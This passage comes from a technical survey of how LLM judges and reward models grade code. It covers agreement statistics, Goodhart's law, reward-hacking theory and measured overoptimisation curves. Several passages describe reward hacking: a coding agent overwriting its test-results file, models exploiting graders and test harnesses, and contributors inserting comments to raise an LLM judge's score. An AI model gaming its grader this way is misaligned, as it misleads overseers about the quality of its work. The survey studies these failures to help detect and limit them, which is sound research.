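Judges do better on such rules partly because the prompt contains everything they need. A model can find a forbidden library by comparing the rule with the code. Deciding whether a completion suits a codebase requires information that is mostly missing from the prompt, such as the team's conventions and what the programmer plans to write next. Review comments are difficult to judge for the same reason, since a reported bug may depend on code that the judge isn't given. People also agree more about rules than about style, which gives the judge a more definite target.

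Correctness is an intermediate case. The evidence is in the code, but the judge has to predict what the program will do when it runs, and extra reasoning helps. That would explain why reasoning models gained so much in *CodeJudgeBench*. In TRACE, by contrast, GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o on completions (63% to 54% on stable verdicts) but was no better on edits or in chat. Better reasoning probably can't make up for information about the user that is missing from the prompt.

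Judges still miss faults that show only when the code runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes judges, built on a frontier model family released that year, that scored code from 1 to 5. One service repeatedly allocated memory and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. A library contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and cited the faulty error handling as a strength, calling it defensive. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

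### How an agreement figure can mislead

Researchers often report how well a judge agrees with the average or median of several human ratings and compare this with how well the raters agree with one another. The comparison favours the judge, because a median contains less random error than any single rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on 124 Java methods that nine students had each rated for readability. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.23. Mistral Large, the best judge in the original study, reached 0.28 against the median, so it seemed to outperform people.

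He and colleagues then compared each student with the median of the other eight, and the human figure rose to 0.40. A rough calculation shows why. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.23, about 23% of the variation in a score reflects a shared opinion and 77% is individual noise. Averaging eight raters reduces the noise to about 0.10, and one rater's correlation with that average is

$$ \frac{0.23}{\sqrt{0.23 + 0.77/8}} \approx 0.40 $$

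The exact match with the measured value is partly luck, because the study used medians and alpha instead of averages and correlations. By the same arithmetic, a judge that reproduced the shared opinion perfectly would reach about 0.85 against nine raters, so 0.28 is far below what is possible.

Looking only at disputed items can also make a judge seem better than it is. Researchers selected code summaries because three raters had given them three different scores for content. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the raters' median at 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was near zero. When a person took the judge's place and the summaries were selected because the other raters disagreed, that person also appeared to beat the raters, and by more than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries.

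The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19 on readability, significantly below the human score of 0.40. Two techniques that combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.46 and 0.52, statistically indistinguishable from a person, but neither did as well at rating code summaries and commit messages (the short notes that accompany a change). No newer judge beat the best judge from the original studies in more than four of nine comparisons. Only the readability ratings concern code itself, and they come from students rating single methods, which is very different from a maintainer deciding on a patch.

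High agreement on one set of examples may also not carry over to another. Skywork Critic scored 93% on RewardBench, a standard test for graders. In TRACE, only 63% of its stable verdicts on completions and 56% of those on edits matched the developers' verdicts.

The risk is greatest when developers adjust a judge until it agrees with a small sample. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until its score exactly matched the human score on 12 of them (80%). On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt matched on 28 (51.9%). If it still matched on the original 12, it matched on only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to 93%.

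Besides tuning on too few examples, some of the fall may reflect differences in how the directories were labelled. Senior engineers had scored only the 15 directories, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of their scores on average had labelled the other 39. Over four revisions of the judge's instructions, agreement on the full set stayed between 43% and 46%. It reached 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, a gain of five directories over the previous version. The average error was then 0.57 points on the five-point scale. Even a small average error can do great harm when a training procedure selects the code that the judge overrates most.

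## Why selecting for a high score enlarges the grader's error

To see why selection favours overrated code, write a patch's score as

$$ G = Q + \varepsilon $$

where Q is the patch's actual quality and ε is the total error, the sum of the grader gap and the reviewer gap. Suppose ε is independent of quality and averages zero over the patches a coding model normally writes. The score is then right on average for a random patch but too high on average for the winner of a best-of-n selection. Hold one patch's quality fixed, along with the scores of its rivals. The patch wins only if its error is above some threshold, and errors above a threshold average more than errors in general. If three patches each deserve 5 and have errors of −1, 0 and 1, the winner scores 6 and still deserves 5.

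There is a limit to how far selection can enlarge the error. With π₀ and π again the policies before and after optimisation, let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of output y. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$ \big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\varepsilon]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,\varepsilon]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\varepsilon^2]} $$

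For best-of-n without ties, the first factor is n/√(2n−1), which is 2.9 for n = 16 and 11.3 for n = 256. A grader with a root-mean-square error of 0.5 on random patches could therefore overrate the winners of best-of-256 by as much as 5.7 on average. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a bound of this kind to compare selection rules. The bound describes the worst case, and how much the error actually grows, and whether quality suffers, depends on how the errors are distributed.

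### Normal errors slow progress but do not reverse it

Suppose Q and ε are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_Q² and σ_ε². To find the expected quality of a patch with score g, look for a number λ that makes Q − λG uncorrelated with G:

$$ \mathrm{Cov}(Q - \lambda G,\, G) = \sigma_Q^2 - \lambda(\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} $$

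Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so Q − λG averages zero whatever the score is. Hence

$$ \mathbb{E}[Q \mid G = g] = \lambda g, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid G = g] = (1-\lambda)\, g $$

On average, each extra point of score adds λ points of quality and 1 − λ points of error. If both variances are 1, half of every gain is error. Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner of best-of-n then has an expected score of √2·m_n and an expected quality of half that. Increasing n from 16 to 256 raises the expected score from 2.50 to 4.00 and the expected quality from 1.25 to 2.00, so the gap between them also grows from 1.25 to 2.00.

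The score also becomes less informative among the patches that survive selection. In this example, it correlates with quality at 0.71 across all patches but at only 0.30 within the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call such a case benign, because quality goes on rising while the correlation falls towards zero. They also allow quality and error to have a covariance c, which changes the slope from λ to

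$$ \frac{\sigma_Q^2 + c}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 2c} $$

The slope of expected quality against score is the covariance between score and quality divided by the variance of the score. When quality and error are jointly normal, this slope is the same at every level of selection. If it is positive at the start, selecting for a higher score therefore always raises expected quality. Expected quality can rise and then fall only when quality and error are not jointly normal.

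Even a perfect grader can improve quality only by a limited amount. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled the quality of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. They proved that a policy K nats from its starting point gains at most σ√(2K), which is 2σ at two nats and 4σ at eight. If the grader learns from M comparisons, and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any given task, the gain is also at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). With p at 1%, this limit is 4.2σ for 350,000 comparisons and only 4.4σ for twice as many.

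### How a rare flaw makes quality fall

Now suppose the grader makes one systematic error and no random ones. Ordinary patches make up 99% of the coding model's output. Their quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the grader ranks them in the correct order. The other 1% have a flaw, such as the retry that can charge a customer twice, and a quality of −1. The grader always ranks these above every ordinary patch.

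Best-of-n returns an ordinary patch only if none of the n patches has the flaw, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

$$ 0.99^n\, m_n - (1 - 0.99^n) $$

The table compares this grader with the noisy one from the normal example.

| n | Noisy grader: quality of winner | Blind-spot grader: chance that winner is flawed | Blind-spot grader: quality of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
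| 1 | 0.00 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.36 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 92% | −0.71 |

Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 raises the expected value of the best ordinary patch from 1.77 to 2.34, but it also triples the chance that a flawed patch wins. With 256 samples, the winner is usually flawed, and its average quality is well below that of a single random patch.

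Yet the blind-spot grader does far better on an ordinary accuracy test. It is wrong only when one patch of a pair has the flaw and the other is worth more than −1. This happens in 1.7% of random pairs, so the grader is right about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the noisy grader. But at n = 64, selecting with the noisy grader yields more than twice the quality. The accuracy test misses this because random pairs rarely include the patches that win when n is large. If only 0.1% of patches had the flaw, the blind-spot grader would be right on 99.8% of pairs, but quality would still peak at around n = 100 and then fall.

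Harder selection picks patches with higher scores, so the outcome depends on how expected quality changes with the score at the top of the range. For the noisy grader, expected quality rises in a straight line. For the blind-spot grader, it rises and then drops to −1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out cases in between, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1 and errors independent of it. With exponentially distributed errors, expected quality rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, it rises and then falls back to the average of unselected patches, because nearly every extreme score comes from a huge error that was equally likely for any patch.

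If the grader's errors are independent of patch quality, selecting for a high score cannot push expected quality below that starting average, because a better patch is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Selection does net harm only if the large errors fall mainly on bad patches, as in the blind-spot example. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an extreme case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but the worst options have the most extreme errors. In this case, expected quality falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

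### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The usual paraphrase of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

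*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as quality, as in the normal model. The top-scoring patch out of 16 is probably good, but the grader has probably also overrated it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. In the normal model, we correct the score by multiplying it by λ. This gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, but the same patch still wins if λ is the same for every patch.

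In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches scores at which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The grader may have learned too simple a rule from a narrow range of examples. If the patches in its training data had comments on at most a fifth of their lines, and the better patches had more comments, it might give its highest score to a file that is mostly comments. The relationship may also change. Splitting a long function makes code easier to follow, until the pieces are so small that a reader has to jump between dozens of them. The blind-spot example is also extremal, because the highest scores all belong to a different kind of patch.

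*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the optimiser changes something that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful developers tend to write both correct code and thorough tests, so patches with many tests are usually better. A coding model that adds trivial tests raises its score without making its code more correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may be correlated with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the measure in this category. For a coding agent, that could mean overwriting the file that holds its test results.

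*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. For example, a contributor who knows that an LLM judge screens pull requests could add comments designed to raise the judge's score. When the designers create the incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. Reinforcement learning against a grader creates such an incentive. The 2022 scaling-laws paper describes its models as too weak for adversarial strategies and warns that its fitted curves might fail for stronger ones. Lambert's more recent *Lecture 9* describes models that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task.

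### Heavy-tailed errors and the limits of a KL limit

Developers often penalise or cap the KL divergence from the starting policy during training, to keep the policy near outputs that the grader scores reliably. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that this can fail if the grader's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. When scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

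The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high score t and a constant c, raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and scale down all other outputs in proportion. This adds at least about c to the average score. If p_t was the original probability of scoring above t, then for large t

$$ \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{p_t} $$

Suppose p_t = 1/t³ and c = 10. Outputs above t then score 1.5t on average.

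| Threshold t | New share of outputs above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | about 15 | 0.002 |

The probability of an extreme output falls faster than the divergence needed to make it likelier rises. With a normal distribution, the probability p_t of an output beyond t is roughly e^(−t²/2). Raising that probability to c/t takes a divergence of about ct/2, which grows with t.

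If the extreme scores are errors, the policy in the last row writes almost exactly the same code as before, and the code's quality has hardly changed. "Catastrophic" refers to this failure to gain anything, and the theorem does not imply that quality falls below its starting level. It proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds.

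They also proved that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The result depends on independence. Suppose quality is standard normal and the grader is exact except on mediocre patches, with quality between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But most high scores go to mediocre patches that the grader overrates, and the expected quality of patches scoring above a threshold never exceeds 1, however high the threshold.

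Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones for chat and found scores that were close to normally distributed or showed no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They did not test graders of code. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 cannot have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, but it could always give a 5 to code with a particular flaw, which would be enough to reverse the gains. Kwa and colleagues suspect that overoptimisation happens in practice because reward models' errors depend on quality.

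A later experiment isolated the effect of the tail. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model on scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with their signs kept. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores far larger. Under a KL penalty, ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The ratings held up much better under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in an output's probability. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it would have chosen the same responses at every power.

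A tight KL limit guarantees that average quality cannot change much in either direction. If quality runs from 0 to 10, then by Pinsker's inequality, moving K nats changes its average by at most 10√(K/2). This bound is one point at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 10 points, the whole scale, so it guarantees nothing. A KL limit also doesn't distinguish changes that improve quality from changes that reduce it. Restricting a policy to outputs that originally had a combined probability of p moves it ln(1/p) nats, whether those were its best outputs or its worst. Restricting it to the 1% of patches that are flawed takes 4.6 nats.

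### Why almost any imperfect grader is hackable

One could ask for a grader with which a higher average score never means lower average quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when this is possible. Let J_G(π) be a policy's average score and J_Q(π) its average quality. The two measures are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

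$$ J_G(\pi) < J_G(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_Q(\pi) > J_Q(\pi') $$

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. The main theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a region where any small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. On such a set, two unhackable measures must rank all policies identically, unless one gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

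The condition is so strict because averages are linear in the probabilities. Suppose a task has three possible patches, with quality 0, 1 and 3, and the grader scores them 0, 2 and 3, which puts them in the right order. A policy that always writes the middle patch has an average score of 2 and an average quality of 1. A policy that writes the worst and best patches equally often averages 1.5 on both. The policy with lower quality therefore gets the higher average score. To rule out every such reversal, the score would have to be a straight-line function of quality.

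Considering only policies that score nearly the highest, or that are almost deterministic, does not help, because these sets also contain open sets. The problem can be avoided when the list of policies is finite. For example, if a team only has to choose between three finished models, each of which always writes one of the three patches, a grader that scores them 0, 0 and 1 never favours the worse model. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list always allows some unhackable measure that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. A grader trained on human comparisons is not guaranteed to be one of these unhackable measures.

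The theorem gives little indication of how much harm to expect. In the three-patch example, the grader is hackable, but fully optimising its score still produces a policy that always writes the best patch. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition counts every reversal, including small ones and ones that training is unlikely to encounter. Training tries only some policies, and developers can stop it early.

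*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. Hacking occurs when a score correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, but optimising for that score leaves the policy worse than it started. By this definition, the blind-spot grader is hackable, unlike the three-patch grader. If flawed patches score 5 and ordinary patches score what they are worth, the blind-spot grader's scores initially correlate with quality at 0.85. But the policy with the highest average score writes almost only flawed patches.

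Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective over a vast range of outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe and a sufficiently capable optimiser causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. In the blind-spot example, the best limit is about 16 samples. That limit depends on how common the flaw is and how much harm it does. Developers can't infer either from the grader's score, which keeps rising as the number of samples grows.

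## Measured curves: how much optimisation helps before it harms

To find where quality starts to fall, researchers need gold-standard scores at many levels of optimisation pressure. Paying people to provide them is too expensive, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs many judgements. Most experiments therefore use a large reward model to provide the gold-standard scores.

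### A gold model in place of the reviewers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, established the method that later studies followed. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model, whose scores were never shown to the optimiser.

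The gold model stands in for reviewers' judgement here, so the grader gap is the difference between its score and the small grader's. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small grader's score kept rising.

### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The researchers plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this depends only on n. Rank all the outputs the policy might produce by their score, and let u be the share that rank below a given output. For a random output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore

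$$ \mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} $$

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 4.55 nats for n = 256.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound. It is accurate when the policy rarely draws the same output twice. If a policy has only two outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most eliminate one of them, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Short code fixes can be similar. If the highest-scoring patch is a one-line change that the policy writes 10% of the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats, about half of what the formula gives for n = 256.

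### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their data:

$$ R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) $$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and from grader to grader. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1).

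For an invented best-of-n grader with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at 4 nats, or about 148 samples, but is quite flat around the peak. Sixteen samples give 90% of the greatest possible gain, so stopping early loses little of it.

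Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

### Larger graders, more data and KL penalties

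Larger graders had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold score fell less under heavy optimisation. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, graders of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

In a comparison of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy did not exploit the grader more. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the grader overrated both by about the same amount. The comparison covers only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

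Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't carry over to the other. When the researchers compared the methods at equal grader scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

At any given divergence, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the grader's score but not the gold score. The penalty's only benefit was that training settled at a smaller divergence, which the researchers could have achieved by stopping earlier. They warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

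### The same peak without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with

$$ r(x, y) = c \,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} $$

where c is a constant. The policy then acts as its own reward model, since an output's implied score is high if training has made that output more likely. A smaller c lets the policy move further from its starting point.

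*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two similar methods on summarising Reddit posts. The study trained models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, with seven values of the constant that limits KL divergence. As the gold standard, it used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with human ones. For all three methods, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Models with a loose limit often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant with a different loss function.

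The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall but don't settle the curve's exact form. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues also found no visible relationship between the implied scores' accuracy on comparisons and the quality of the summaries.

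### How data limits useful optimisation

The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in their September 2026 paper. It combines the two limits on the gain given earlier: σ√(2K) for a policy that moves K nats, and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) for a grader that learns from M comparisons, where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p the share of responses relevant to a task. The greatest achievable gain then grows roughly as

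$$ \sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)} $$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Beyond a certain K, further optimisation has no more information about quality to use.

The proof of the first limit assumes that the starting policy chooses without knowing the responses' qualities, which are independent normal draws as before. A standard inequality bounds how much the average of any quantity can change when a distribution moves K nats. Applied to quality multiplied by a positive number t, it gives

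$$ t \cdot \text{gain} \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2} $$

Dividing by t and choosing the t that makes the bound smallest, √(2K)/σ, gives the limit.

The limit from data follows from counting the responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest, whose expected value is therefore just the average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that are relevant to its task, of which there are at most 2pM on average. The second limit follows from a standard bound on the expected maximum of that many normal draws.

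Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to these limits. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them all using no more than M comparisons. For each task, it draws up to e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked, which moves the policy at most K nats. When both K and the number of relevant comparisons are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound, even with noisy labels.

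To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and graders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chats, roughly a third of them about coding, and had a small language model write 600 responses to each. They paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. For each grader size, they trained ten versions, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for each. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each grader reached.

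For the smallest grader, the proposed rule, a straight line in √ln M, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in √M explained 80%, and a line in M 57%. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the proposed rule, because √ln M is nearly a straight-line function of ln M over this range. The proposed rule fitted significantly better than ln M for the two larger graders, as long as the labels were exact. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed a third of the labels, the proposed rule still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest grader, but ln M did marginally better.

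The experiments show that returns to data diminish very quickly, which matters more than the exact form of the rule. If the peak were proportional to √ln M, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would raise the peak by 40%. Doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

The theory also suggests that K should grow in step with ln(pM), because a smaller K leaves gains unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the data therefore justifies raising K by about 0.69 nats. In best-of-n, K is close to ln n − 1 when n is large, so n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

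However, a developer can't calculate a safe limit directly from this rule, because nobody knows p for a real set of coding tasks and the theory fixes K only up to a constant. The bounds also concern the best possible use of the data, so they show when gains must stop but not how steeply quality falls afterwards if the grader has a harmful blind spot. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing responses. Actual reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so the rule may need a different constant there or may not hold at all.

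### Whether a benchmark score predicts the curve

Measuring a full curve is expensive. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, had to score more than 500,000 answers per grader, 1,024 for each of 500 maths problems. Developers usually choose a grader by its accuracy on a benchmark instead. The study asked whether that accuracy predicts behaviour under optimisation, using 14 graders and the correct answers as the gold standard. It summarises each grader's curve in one number,

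$$ \gamma = \frac{\int |f(d) - g(d)|\, dd}{\int f(d)\, dd} $$

where f is the gold curve and g the grader's own. If the two coincide, γ is 0. The number measures exaggeration more than harm. In the earlier example with normal errors, the score rises twice as fast as quality, so γ would be 1 even though quality never falls. In practice γ was still informative, and it explained more than 70% of the variation in maths performance after reinforcement learning.

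Graders' scores on the maths questions in the RewardBench benchmark explained only 3% of the variation in γ. Each question pairs a correct solution by a person with a wrong one by an early version of GPT-4. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 407, so a grader could often tell them apart by length. When Kim and colleagues had a model rewrite the correct solutions step by step and took the wrong ones from various models, the scores explained 82% of the variation. This rose to 94% when they used three correct and three wrong solutions per problem and required the grader to rank every correct one above every wrong one.

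The benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting reinforcement learning results, so the researchers advise against tuning a benchmark to γ alone. They repeated part of the study on short Python problems with nine graders, and their design again predicted best-of-16 results better than two existing benchmarks did.

How well a benchmark score predicts results also depends on how developers use the grader. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 graders on a harder benchmark and found that scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven tests, one of them on programming. In 17 experiments with reinforcement learning, a very low benchmark score predicted poor results, but graders scoring from 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring graders did badly, apparently because they were built on a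 different base model from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Best-of-16 moves the policy less than 2 nats, so the grader mostly scores ordinary outputs, whereas training can produce outputs unlike any in the benchmark.

Two LLM judges with nearly the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the policies trained against them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a model specialised for judging. The two judges' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers trained the same policy against each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on a set of tests that included code improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

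A possible explanation is that judges often pick the better response for the wrong reasons. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with written reasons that missed the real difference between the responses, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Such a judge might prefer the better answer because it has bullet points. The benchmark counts that verdict as correct, but a policy trained with the judge can learn to add bullet points without improving anything else. Across the judges in the study, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also right. These figures come from a handful of judges, and another model, Gemini 3 Pro, both assessed the reasons and wrote or compiled the reference explanations.

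For best-of-n, it is possible to say exactly which part of a grader's ranking matters. If Q(u) is the average quality of outputs at rank u, the expected quality of the winner is

$$ V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du $$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that V can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. V at large n depends almost entirely on the top ranks. Benchmark accuracy can easily fail to reveal a problem there, as happened with the blind-spot grader.

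The study checked 65 combinations of task and grader, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six combinations, the top-ranked responses were worse than average. All six involved MBPP+, a set of Python problems and the only coding task of the five; the others covered maths, science, general knowledge and following instructions. If every grader scored every task, six of the 13 graders had this problem on code. One grader did best with n = 2, and by n = 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. Even the usual advice to optimise only a little can therefore allow too much optimisation for code. Gui and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a rising curve, because a flaw in the very highest ranks may not show until n is larger.

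### What a gold model cannot reveal

Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small grader chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose an answer about tornadoes, which it scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, so the experiment would count it as an improvement on the sponge.

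This matters more for code review than for riddles. An experiment with a gold model measures only the gap between the grader and the gold model, because the gold model's preferences count as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. If a gold model had learned from the reviewers in the payment example, its score would rise as the policy wrote more patches that can charge a customer twice. A grader that copied the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimisation, even as these patches became more common.

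Kim and colleagues, like Gui and colleagues, avoided this circularity by using tests or known answers as the gold standard, but only for correctness. None of these curves covers maintainability or security, where reviewers' shared blind spots are likely to matter most. If harder selection also favours code that reviewers overrate, actual quality rises more slowly than the gold score and peaks sooner, so a developer who stops where the gold score peaks has stopped too late.

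## Which of the grader's mistakes a model learns to exploit

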